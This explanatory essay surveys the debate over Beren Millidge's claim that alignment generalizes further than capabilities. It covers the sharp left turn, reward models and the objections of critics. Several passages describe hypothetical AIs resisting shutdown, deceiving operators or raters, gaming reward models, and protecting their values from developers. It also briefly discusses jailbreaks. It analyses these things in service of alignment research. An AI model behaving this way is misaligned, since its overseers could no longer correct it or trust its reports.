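# Beren Millidge's "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities"

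## The earlier claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment (2022–2023)

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claimed that once an AI becomes capable enough, its abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behavior will not. Beren Millidge, a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra and former head of research at Conjecture, argued the reverse in his short essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argued that an AI learns to judge outcomes by human values more easily and robustly than it learns to bring outcomes about.

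### The terms

An AI's capabilities are its abilities to predict, plan and bring about results. Its alignment is its tendency to pursue what people want, though Millidge mostly uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to judge outcomes by human values. The distinction between capabilities and alignment is not sharp. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program whose builders want it to win. If it wins more often, it is more capable and also, on one common definition (the AI does what its programmer intends), better aligned.

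A network generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has learned to recognize forks from pictures of ordinary ones. It will probably recognize a new fork of similar design, but it may not recognize a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table. A change between the situations in a network's training and those it encounters later is called a distribution shift.

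Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model that produces the answers is called the policy. People compare its answers and pick the better ones, and developers train a reward model (usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number) to predict those choices. Then they adjust the policy until its answers score well with the reward model.

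### Why reality corrects beliefs and leaves goals alone

Yudkowsky made the claim in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He argues that developers can't let an AI fail a million times at a dangerous task in the real world, so they will have to train it in a cheap, safe setting and then use it in a different one. Any good conduct it learned in training must carry over to the new setting.

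But so must its abilities. Why expect one to survive and not the other?

Yudkowsky argues that questions of fact have something like a single right answer, and that training pushes a system towards it because reality "hits back" when a belief is wrong. An AI with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss (the number that training reduces). Gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to lower the loss, then corrects the mistake. The correction also tends to fit with everything else the AI has learned, because all of it concerns the same world.

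Goals get no such correction. Many different goals fit the same training record, and a mind could hold any of them consistently, even after reflection. For example, an assistant that earns high marks for a long run of honest reports might be pursuing honesty, or it might be pursuing the approval of whoever reads them. Both goals lead to the same behavior until the assistant is in a situation where a lie would go unnoticed.

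People can penalize bad behavior themselves by marking it down, but Yudkowsky identifies two problems with this in the same list. Ratings, unlike the results of a physics experiment, depend on what people see and believe, so an AI could also get high scores by deceiving or replacing the raters. Raters make systematic errors too, and an AI that learned their ratings perfectly would learn those errors.

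He also thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved on ancestral problems could also get people to the Moon. Alignment, in his view, has no such core for gradient descent to find. He mostly asserts this, so it is a weaker argument than the one about feedback, where he at least names a mechanism.

He also claims only that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they "start to generalize far." He expects many of the worst problems to stay hidden at lower levels of ability, so a well-behaved chatbot of modest ability is only weak evidence against his claim.

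### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares turned this into a forecast. He guesses that some team's AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He calls this the sharp left turn and predicts that the AI's alignment will prove shallow at the same moment.

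Millidge describes the view he is answering as one in which an initially aligned AI improves itself so fast that its alignment cannot keep up. Soares's version is broader. He says in a footnote that self-improvement is only one way the sharp left turn could happen, and that humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Soares's argument has three steps. First, good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An AI learns the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning effectively from very different training tasks, because a simple logic underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every particular fact about sharing out apples. Second, this well determines how the AI thinks but not what its objectives are, and no comparable well draws those objectives towards the ones people prefer. Third, becoming more capable breaks restraints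 that seemed to work. An AI with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, so a capable planner has a standing reason to get around a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares expects the habit to disappear, as an arithmetical error does when someone learns arithmetic properly.

He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games and simulations to follow objectives stated in plain English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. The AI answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the training that stopped the AI from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it was training in accurate thinking. The shutdown training fails, and the AI starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

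Soares says in advance that good answers from language models on moral dilemmas are not much evidence either way. He thinks most of the early warning he expects has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He calls this property of his model inconvenient. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could watching AIs pass some threshold of capability with no left turn, but these are weak tests of his model.

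One of the first comments under Soares's post challenged the first step. The commenter accepted that thinking accurately about science and pursuing goals coherently each have a logical structure, but questioned why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. As an analogy, the commenter noted that matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, yet a civilization that has mastered huge amounts of energy still cannot manufacture matter by the ton. If scientific skill arrives long before coherent goal-seeking, people could get a lot of useful work out of AI before the third step applies.

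### Apes, condoms and the evolution analogy

The argument for this claim rests on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, counting relatives' offspring in proportion to kinship. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which promoted fitness well enough at the time. It did not give them the aim of maximizing fitness, and they could not have reasoned about such an aim anyway. Their descendants understand the criterion, but they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

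Yudkowsky stresses that the break came long after the start of farming, in a rapid burst of technology that upset many of the old arrangements at once. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), describes this burst as a distribution shift that humans generated for themselves. Ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control were not among the options in the ancestral environment. People's methods of finding things out kept working because experiments still separated true ideas from false ones, but people had no equally reliable way to separate good from bad.

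Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes both halves of the analogy, the leap in ability and the failure of alignment. Pope attributes the leap to a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Animals passed on their genes, but what they had learned was lost when they died. He estimates that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one small genetic adjustment. Once culture let people hand down even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope argues that AI development has no similar untapped source of progress, because developers already put their computing power into training one big model instead of breeding and deleting millions of small ones. He also rejects Soares's condom example, which treats modern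 people as a trained system given new inputs. A modern brain learns from modern life from birth, so Pope considers it a fresh training run on different data, and its behavior poor evidence about what a trained AI will do when its surroundings change.

Pope concedes that sudden gains could come from AIs that do AI research or AIs that seek out their own training data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that these look very much like human culture, in which people work out how to teach others and prepare the material for it. Many copies of a human-level researcher running at machine speed might well accelerate progress by orders of magnitude, which would count as a sharp turn. The objection seriously weakens Pope's case about speed, but it does less against his point about fresh training runs, which is the one that bears on alignment. According to the *Response*,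 even that point offers little reassurance, because if values depend so heavily on the details of each run, every new and more capable AI brings another risk that its values will turn out badly.

Yudkowsky relies heavily on the evolution analogy, as the only case anyone has seen of an optimizing process producing general intelligence. Without it, he and Soares would have a theoretical argument but no worked example. But the argument about feedback does not depend on the analogy, and Pope's essay leaves most of that argument untouched.

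### What "generalizes further" means

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment has two meanings, which a reader can confuse without noticing. An exchange in the comments on Ajeya Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023), a hiring notice for the AI safety program of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the difference. A commenter had said the claim seemed "pretty clear". Someone asked what it meant, received two long explanations, and replied that they did not establish the claim in its apparent sense.

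Taken literally, the claim appears to be that skills such as forming accurate beliefs work in a wider range of environments than traits such as honesty or niceness. It is hard to see why that would be true, because a really honest person can be honest in a laboratory or a parliament without having to learn honesty again in each.

The commenter turned out to mean that training an AI with human feedback on varied tasks, in the hope of getting both general ability and robust alignment, will by default produce only the ability. The reason given is that when the tasks are hard and varied enough, little besides real competence scores well on them, but many traits about as simple as honesty score just as well as honesty does.

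Soares's argument depends on the claim about training, because his free parameter is something that training leaves undetermined. If OpenMind had somehow produced an AI that truly cared about what its operators wanted, the first two steps of his argument would give no reason to expect it to stop caring in situations outside the training set. Acceptance of shutdown is a partial exception, because both he and Yudkowsky think it conflicts with planning towards nearly any goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a restatement of the case, states that the main obstacle is not an AI that ends up mistaken about what its supervisors want.

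Millidge's five arguments mostly concern how easily an AI can learn to judge outcomes and how far that ability generalizes. They bear less directly on what training makes an AI pursue.

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had not explained their reasons for the claim in much detail. In 2022 he collected nine arguments for it and seven against, which shows how open the question was before Millidge wrote. Several of the nine restate the points about feedback and the free parameter. Others are new, such as the economic argument that companies will put far more effort into capabilities because capabilities are more profitable and data about the world costs less than data about human preferences.

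One of the seven entries is that the asymmetry doesn't exist, because developers also train on preference data, so bad conduct raises the loss just as a false belief does. The natural reply is Yudkowsky's point that raters are fallible. Another entry, the closest to Millidge's position, is that capability takes a lot of knowledge, while alignment takes only a pointer to knowledge the AI already has. Kumar's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for writing summaries. Summaries are an easy case, though, because a rater who doubts one can read the original.

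## Millidge's argument of May 2024

Millidge wrote his essay in response to a one-sentence guess about reward models in a technical report on training chatbots. He thought that if the guess was right, the case for a sharp left turn was probably wrong.

### The sentence that prompted the essay

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe for RLHF in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy answers a new batch of questions, a judge compares the answers, and the policy trains on the judge's choices. Human judges would be best, but few open-source projects can afford them, so the team instead used a reward model trained on public collections of past comparisons. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. After three rounds of 20,000 questions, the policy beat a version of GPT-4 in 37.2%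 of comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, a chatbot test, after a correction for answer length. The same starting model won 22.5% when trained only on a fixed set of comparisons.

It is a little surprising that this works, because the reward model's labels contain no new human opinions, only what it learned from old comparisons, and a policy can train on those comparisons directly. But several groups had found that such labels improve a policy. One group used Pair-RM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its chatbot scored 26.4% on the same test. Dong and colleagues guessed that such labels help because the reward model "usually generalizes better than the policy". After both have trained on the old comparisons, the policy may still write poor answers to new questions, while the reward model can tell which of those answers are poor.

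They did not test this guess, though other researchers later did. Some of the gain may come simply from training the policy on its own answers, which expose its current mistakes.

Earlier in the same report, Dong and colleagues describe a problem that supports the opposite conclusion. A reward model is trained mostly on the answers of a weak policy, so its scores are accurate for weak answers. As the policy improves, its answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data, and the scores become unreliable. Their remedy is to collect new human ratings of the better answers, which is the expense the reward model was supposed to avoid.

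The two passages are compatible if the guess is about modest novelty, such as new questions of a familiar sort. Soares worried about a far bigger change. Millidge needs the reward model's advantage to hold under that change too, and he gives five arguments that it will.

### Small reward models

Millidge first observes that reward models are small and easy to train. The part that developers add to a language model to produce the score is often a single layer. They put much less effort into this part than into the policy, and it still works. So the language model must already do the hard part of recognizing a good answer.

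The argument is weak where it calls the reward model "small". Dong and colleagues built theirs from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−d), which is about 73% for a gap of 1. The layer added to produce these scores is tiny, but it needs the eight billion parameters underneath it. The policy was also a Llama 3 8B, so this example doesn't show that judging answers takes a smaller model than writing them. Pair-RM is better evidence for that, because the whole model is small.

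Model size also seems to matter for hard cases. On RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers, the team's Llama reward model chose correctly in 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs but only 65% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. A similar reward model based on Gemma 2B, a Google model with about a quarter as many parameters, got 40.8% of the hard pairs right.

Millidge adds that language models are not obviously worse than people at telling ethical from unethical conduct. He expects this because their training data is full of human moral judgments. He is probably right about familiar dilemmas, but the dispute is about unfamiliar ones, and Soares had already discounted good answers to ordinary moral questions as evidence.

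### Assuming the worst

Millidge also thinks uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting. A judge that doesn't know whether something is good can assume it is bad. This rule will reject some good options, but Millidge considers that sensible for AGI, since nobody wants it to experiment much with values. An agent trying to reach a particular result in an unpredictable world has no rule that simple. It has to explore and to guard against surprises in the right way.

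Suppose an AI is choosing between option A, which is worth 5 for certain, and option B, which it estimates at 9 with a standard deviation of 6. If it compares the averages, it picks B. If it first subtracts one standard deviation from each average, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so it picks A.

Now suppose that B would be a disaster, but the AI estimates its value at 9 with a standard deviation of only 1. The cautious score for B is 8, and the AI picks it. The rule helps only if the AI assigns high uncertainty to estimates that could be badly wrong. Neural networks can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data, which are the inputs that matter here.

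Assuming the worst also requires some option that is known to be acceptable. If every option is unfamiliar, including doing nothing, the rule gives little guidance.

According to the theory behind Dong and colleagues' recipe, training should include a second policy that explores answers where uncertainty is high, within a limit on how far it strays from the main policy, because comparisons there are the most informative. This is the opposite of caution, but a developer could explore this way in training and still make the finished AI cautious. A trustworthy judge may, however, depend on a good deal of exploration.

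### Checking and producing

The third argument is that checking is easier than producing. Millidge cites theoretical results that proofs are generally much easier to verify than to find, and suggests that alignment is to some extent like verifying and capabilities like finding. It is fairly easy to judge whether a hypothetical situation would be good, but much harder to find a way to bring it about.

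A standard example of the gap is the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once when only some pairs of towns are joined by roads (a Hamiltonian cycle). Checking a proposed trip takes 20 look-ups, one for each road it needs. Finding a trip by brute force could mean trying 19!/2 possible orders, or about 6 × 10^16. Cleverer methods need only a few hundred million steps, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of towns, while the check needs one more look-up for each added town. Nobody has proved that the gap is unavoidable for puzzles of this kind, and whether it is remains an open question known as the P versus NP problem.

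Checking is easy here because there is a map and everyone agrees on what counts as a road, but there is no comparable reference for judging whether an outcome is good.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank. Judging outcomes with a reward model does well on speed, volume and ranking. It does worse on agreement, because people's values differ, and on accuracy, because some consequences take years to appear.

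The "law" in the title is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This means Millidge's argument partly supports the opposite conclusion. Mathematics and programming often come with excellent checkers, so developers can train those capabilities very hard, but the checkers for "act well in a situation nobody has seen before" are much poorer.

A reader raised a related objection in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, writing that getting from the claim about proofs to the claim about alignment needed much more argument. People may notice problems with easy checks mainly because those are the ones they can make progress on. The reader listed some claims that are very hard to check, including that a piece of software has no security holes and that SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI law, would do more good than harm.

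A defender of the essay replied that the mapping already has plenty of support from other fields. Bosses check their workers' output, shoppers find a decent air conditioner without much investigation, and social reformers are often right about what is wrong with a society but can't design a better one. These examples support a good rule of thumb, but most involve looking at something that already exists, and often the buyer or the boss can send it back.

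The sceptic's next, harder case was a misaligned AI that hands over a million lines of code and says that running it will produce a cure for cancer and do no harm. Someone has to decide whether to trust the code before running it. One flaw is enough to reject it, but failing to find any doesn't show that it is safe. The puzzle about the towns has a similar imbalance. One valid round trip proves that a trip exists, but when a map has none, nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm this in every case.

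The defender said they were less interested in vetting an AI that is already misaligned than in using training data to give an AI good values early on. That is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from checking to whether the training works. A person can also refuse any plan they don't understand and ask for a simpler one. This makes checking easier, but it gives up whatever the AI can do only in ways that people can't follow.

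This disagreement affects many other views about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the writer looks for the smallest change that would turn his views on AI into those of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. His best guess is a single belief, that solutions to problems are generally easy to verify. When he adopts it for the sake of argument, most of his other views come to resemble Christiano's.

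### Judging an action means predicting its effects

There is a further difficulty with the comparison. Millidge mostly writes about judging outcomes, but an AI has to choose actions, and the value of an action depends on what it leads to:

value of action *a* = the sum, over possible outcomes *s*, of P(*s* given *a*) × v(*s*)

Here P is the probability of an outcome if the AI takes the action, and v is how good the outcome would be. Millidge's arguments are about v. Estimating P is prediction, which is a capability.

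Suppose someone proposes draining a marsh to get rid of malaria. A judge with excellent values, who cares in the right proportions about sick children and clean water, could still approve a terrible plan by failing to foresee that the local wells would dry up. Judging the plan well is at least as hard as predicting its important effects.

This doesn't necessarily support Yudkowsky and Soares. An AI that can plan the drainage competently can presumably also predict its effect on the wells, and use that prediction to evaluate the plan. If the AI has good values and acts on them, its judgment of actions should improve along with its capabilities.

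A problem arises when the judge and the planner are different. A person or a small reward model supervising a much more capable AI has to rely on worse predictions than the AI's own. The AI's predictions might account for the wells when the supervisor's don't. The supervisor would then approve bad plans even if v generalized perfectly.

### Critics and children

In his fourth argument, Millidge writes that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to bring it about, and very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. He also thinks judging must be much easier than achieving, because so many more people judge than achieve.

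The number of critics shows that criticism is easy, but not that it is accurate. Not knowing what one wants also looks a lot like a failure of judgment. Millidge treats it as a separate problem that developers have to solve when they choose an AI's objective, but excluding it makes errors of judgment look rarer than they are.

The sceptic in the online discussion also objected that people differ wildly over whether a given US president was great. The defender replied that the claim is about judgments that are mistaken by a person's own values, not disagreements with other people. This makes the claim about people more plausible but weakens the analogy with AI, because an aligned AI has to judge by someone else's values.

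The fifth argument, about children, has the same problem. Young children know very well what they want and when they aren't getting it, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. Millidge concludes that evaluation develops earlier and more robustly than the ability to steer events. But toddlers have direct access to their own wants. A closer comparison would be how early and reliably children learn what their parents want, which Millidge doesn't discuss.

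The example could even support the other side, because a robust preference is reassuring only if it is the right one. In the evolution analogy, natural selection corresponds to the developer, and a child's love of sugar is one of the values it installed. That love appears early and carries over easily to sweets that no ancestor ever tasted, but it is a poor guide to what selection was "training" for.

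### Values almost for free

After the five arguments, Millidge explains why judging should be easy for a language model. He thinks human values are relatively simple to compute, and that people talk about them so constantly that a model learning to predict human text has an enormous amount of data about them. For instance, a model can better predict the replies to someone who admits reading a partner's diary if it has learned what people think about privacy and trust. On this view, a model learns values mostly "for free" as part of learning about the world in general.

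Millidge's argument is a serious reply to Yudkowsky's argument about feedback, which was that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. What humans value is also a fact about the world, and a model that gets it wrong will predict human text badly, so ordinary training does correct its beliefs about values. It doesn't follow that the model will adopt those values, and critics have focused on this gap between knowing values and acting on them.

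For the other half of the comparison, Millidge cites the general struggles of AI agents, which could discuss the world fluently but had trouble carrying out long projects in it. That was a fair description in May 2024, but agents have improved so much since then that it is now weak evidence for a lasting difference, since developers may simply have achieved fluency first.

### What Millidge concedes

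Millidge doesn't claim that alignment is solved. He says people still have to decide which values to give an AI, whether a combination of many people's preferences or a set of supposedly universal principles. A judge that generalizes well doesn't help with that decision, because it generalizes whatever standard it has learned.

The choice can determine what counts as a failure. *beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, a discussion of another essay by Millidge, includes his defense of Anthropic's AI model Claude after a study by the company raised concerns about deception. He argues that Claude was reasoning well from the values Anthropic had given it, and that the results would be an alignment failure only if those values had included an absolute ban on deception or if Anthropic thought of alignment mainly as obedience. A commenter raises the case in which Claude has also developed goals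 that Anthropic doesn't endorse and tries to train away. A model that protects good values from its developers might also protect bad ones.

Another concession is about how to put values into an agent. Model-based agents predict the results of different plans and choose the plan with the best score. Millidge says that giving such an agent a particular goal is trivial, because a developer can change how it scores plans. Model-free agents learn by trial and error which actions tend to earn rewards, and they may never consult an explicit goal. Millidge expects powerful AIs to combine both approaches, as people do, and admits that he doesn't fully understand how values get into the model-free part.

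This is a bigger concession than his brief treatment suggests, because trial and error could teach an AI to pursue approval instead of honesty.

His last major concession concerns over-optimization, which happens when training pushes a policy so hard towards a high score that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Every reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, and a policy trained to get high scores will tend to find them. Millidge thinks the danger is greatest when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, which he says is typical of current systems, and when nothing limits how far training can go.

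Dong and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. They compared their own reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older, larger model with a stronger bias towards long answers (the correlation between length and score was 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for theirs). The policy they trained with UltraRM wrote longer answers and won only 20.7% of its length-corrected comparisons, against 37.2% for the policy trained with their own model. They suggest that UltraRM may also favor code with many comments that look helpful but that human judges find useless. Yet UltraRM's preferences seemed easier for the policy to learn, which is a problem for Millidge's first argument because a reward signal can be easy to learn and still be worse.

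Developers have ways to limit the damage. A common one is to subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point, so that training maximizes

reward − η × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Dong and colleagues used a value of 0.1. They also cite an earlier training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of the two probabilities exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. With η at 0.1, a change of that size costs an answer 2.5 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model can judge, but it can't tell a real improvement from an exploited mistake, so it holds back both.

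The team also tried subtracting points for length. The average answer shrank from 656 to 382 on their length measure, and the win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose to 41.9%. On another chatbot test, Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 29.1% to 22.1%, perhaps because that test is itself biased towards long answers. The known flaw in the judge was easy enough to fix, but checking the fix required a second judge, and the two available gave conflicting results.

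Millidge favors giving powerful agents what he calls "homeostatic" values. A thermostat is homeostatic because it heats a room to a set temperature and then stops. An AI with such values would have less reason to push any score to the extremes where a reward model's mistakes are likely to be worst. Millidge leaves open how to build such an AI.

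## Objections that knowing human values is not the same as acting on them (2024–2026)

Millidge argues that a language model learns what people value with almost no extra training as it learns to predict their writing. The main objections to his essay accept that AIs will understand human values, but question why that should make an AI act on them. A good con artist, for example, understands what people value and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

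### A dispute about data

In September 2024, a critic of Millidge's claim cited jailbreaks in an online argument with a defender of it. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. They put the model in an unfamiliar situation where its refusals fail but its abilities remain, which looks like a small case of what Yudkowsky predicted.

The defender, who credited Millidge with the idea, replied that most jailbreaks are misuse: a person wants something offensive and gets it. That is true, but the developers had trained the model to refuse, and the training failed in these cases. A better reply might be that refusals come from a small amount of training late in the process, so they are weak evidence about what the model had already learned from billions of pages.

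The critic's deeper objection was that a model gains capabilities by default when it learns to predict reality, but not alignment. Learning what people value is one part of learning about reality. The critic used "alignment" to mean what an AI pursues, not how well it judges, and saw no reason why accurate predictions should produce it.

The defender answered that training data influences a model's goals as well as its knowledge. Data on human values is plentiful, so a model should adopt those values as well as learn about them. Developers could also generate synthetic text that shows good conduct and train on it early, before the model knows how to deceive anyone.

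Data shapes conduct, and a model trained on courteous letters will write courteous letters. But human writing also contains much cruelty and fraud, and a good predictor has to reproduce those when the context calls for them. Another participant noted that a language model imitates different sorts of people depending on the prompt, and that few people are kind or wise enough to be safe with enormous power. The defender agreed that copying humans isn't good enough for a superhuman AI, and said synthetic data will probably be necessary for that reason. That plan is sensible, but it means the model no longer gets the right values simply by learning from human writing. Somebody has to decide what the synthetic data should show, then check whether the model learned what was intended.

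MIRI's side of the debate had already distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into the AI's preferences. They accepted that the first is necessary for the second, but compared it to having smooth ball bearings when building a perpetual motion machine. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* raises the same concern in practical terms, arguing that models need to behave well for the right reasons because that would justify trusting them where nobody can check.

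### Byrnes on what Millidge assumes

The most detailed answer to Millidge by name is *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, in which Byrnes tries to reconcile him with Soares. In Byrnes's summary of Millidge, which is fair and perhaps clearer than the original, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. So if they can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. An AI that shared his preferences could refuse to help make one long before anyone could, and in doubtful cases it could ask a person or act cautiously.

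Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful could follow that motive in many unfamiliar situations. But he thinks this assumes the motive is robust, which the pessimists dispute. They expect a capable AI to keep changing its own ideas and options, and doubt that a trained motive would survive those changes.

### Open-ended learning and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes expects those changes to come from a kind of learning that generates ideas, selects the ones that work, and accumulates the results so that later ideas can build on them. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They get no new data, yet they come out knowing more mathematics.

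Selection requires a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, could teach itself chess because it had a simulator that recognized checkmate without error. In mathematics, AIs can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Law, business and moral philosophy have no such checker. People in those fields rely heavily on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and coherent. Discernment can improve with practice.

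He grants some truth to the cynical reply that fields without an outside check are mostly a mess. But he thinks even experimental science depends on discernment, because some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement.

If discernment works in moral philosophy, that could partly support Millidge's argument, because an AI that has it should be able to extend human values sensibly to new situations. But the AI would be better at working out what is good without necessarily being more inclined to do it.

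In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available AI had all three ingredients to a significant degree. Models could often identify implausible ideas, but until developers retrained them, they could build on those judgments only within the text they were working on. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture.

The remark about conjectures is out of date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified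 it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is weaker evidence about judgment without an outside checker, because Lean is the kind of checker that Byrnes said mathematics has and moral philosophy lacks. But Lean only confirms that each step follows. It doesn't identify which of the countless valid steps are worth taking, so the search presumably needed some discernment too. A long formal proof also accumulates results, since later steps can use anything already proved, even though the model's weights stay the same. So AI can probably now combine something like all three ingredients where a perfect checker exists. This makes Byrnes's scenario more pressing, because he worries about what an AI will want once it can learn this way in every field.

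### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to be a good analogy, so he uses a story instead. In it, a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to be good at passing on their genes. She gave them brains that learn over a lifetime, and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested the design in Africa, adjusted it, left, and came back in 2025. Ev stands for the programmers, the learning in a human lifetime stands for the training of an AI, and Ev's long absence stands for a period in which AIs work things out without close supervision.

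Much of what Ev finds would surprise her. Some people care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. People take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and they satisfy their urge to explore in video games. If they explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, but almost nobody does. The lack of that explicit desire did little harm in Ev's test environment, but mattered much more once people could remake their surroundings.

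Two of the writers Byrnes reviews, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think humans have turned out fairly well by evolution's standard because people still have children and haven't gone extinct. Byrnes replies that his argument only requires Ev to be surprised. Nobody can say whether she would be satisfied, because the story leaves her exact goal open. If people replaced their DNA with a synthetic substitute, she might be delighted or horrified.

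But surprise is a much weaker conclusion than disaster. One commenter pointed out that people still avoid injury, even though the dangers now include car crashes. They expected a well-trained AI to do some wild things but to keep a heavily reinforced rule against killing humans. This is reasonable, since some of Ev's drives did last, but she would have struggled to predict which ones would keep working as she intended.

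Pope's point about fresh training runs also partly applies to the story, because an AI might encounter a changed world only after its main training. Byrnes answers that a capable AI, like an adult human, never really stops learning.

### Why Byrnes doubts the optimists' replies

Developers can supervise their AIs much more closely than Ev supervised humans, so an optimist might expect people to take part in every round of discovery and clarify their preferences as new options appear. Byrnes is happy with AI that people use in this way, but he expects someone eventually to build AIs that make discoveries entirely on their own. He thinks AI could multiply the speed of alignment research only once such AIs exist, which is also when the danger begins.

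Another hope is that an autonomous AI would apply its ingenuity only to its task. An AI that designs proteins would look for clever ways to design proteins, but not for clever new ways to satisfy its own underlying drives. Byrnes asks what would keep it from looking for those too. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires an AI to reflect on its own thinking, which leads it to rethink its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he believes this. He considers the hope neither safe by default nor doomed, which leaves open the point that matters most for Millidge.

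Byrnes also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments choose to fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that talked them out of it would need better judgment than the people whose preferences it learned. Millidge's argument doesn't cover this because it uses human preferences as its standard, although Millidge had said that choosing the right values is a separate problem. Noosphere89, in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, is more hopeful about using obedient AIs to persuade people to act more safely. Byrnes replied that this would work only if the people in charge of the AIs were already unusually wise and foresighted.

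Developers might also improve on Ev by giving an AI an explicit goal, instead of drives that happened to produce the right behavior during testing. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to stay intact through endless rounds of new ideas and options, which has no historical precedent. Byrnes leans pessimistic but is quite uncertain.

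His last option is to trust the process without predicting the result, as people do with the next generation of humans. Developers could try to give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like human ones, then accept whatever those AIs came to want on reflection. He doesn't think current training does this by default.

### Replies from the commenters

One commenter on Byrnes's review objected that Ev had only a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of anecdotes that include other people's reactions, as well as from court judgments and thousands of philosophy books. The commenter also expected progress to be gradual, except for AIs that improve themselves. Gradual progress would let developers fix the problems in each generation of models before building the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher, has estimated that the computing power needed for a model's initial training grows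 as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes about 6.7 times as much computing power (1.1^20).

Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains, and so without more computing power. By "sharp left turn" he means the start of this kind of self-directed learning in AI, so he thinks the behavior of earlier models can't settle the argument. Awkwardly, their behavior can't settle Soares's forecast either. Byrnes does at least identify something to watch for, and his reply about computing power seems right. The point about richer data is also good, but it mostly concerns how well an AI will understand people.

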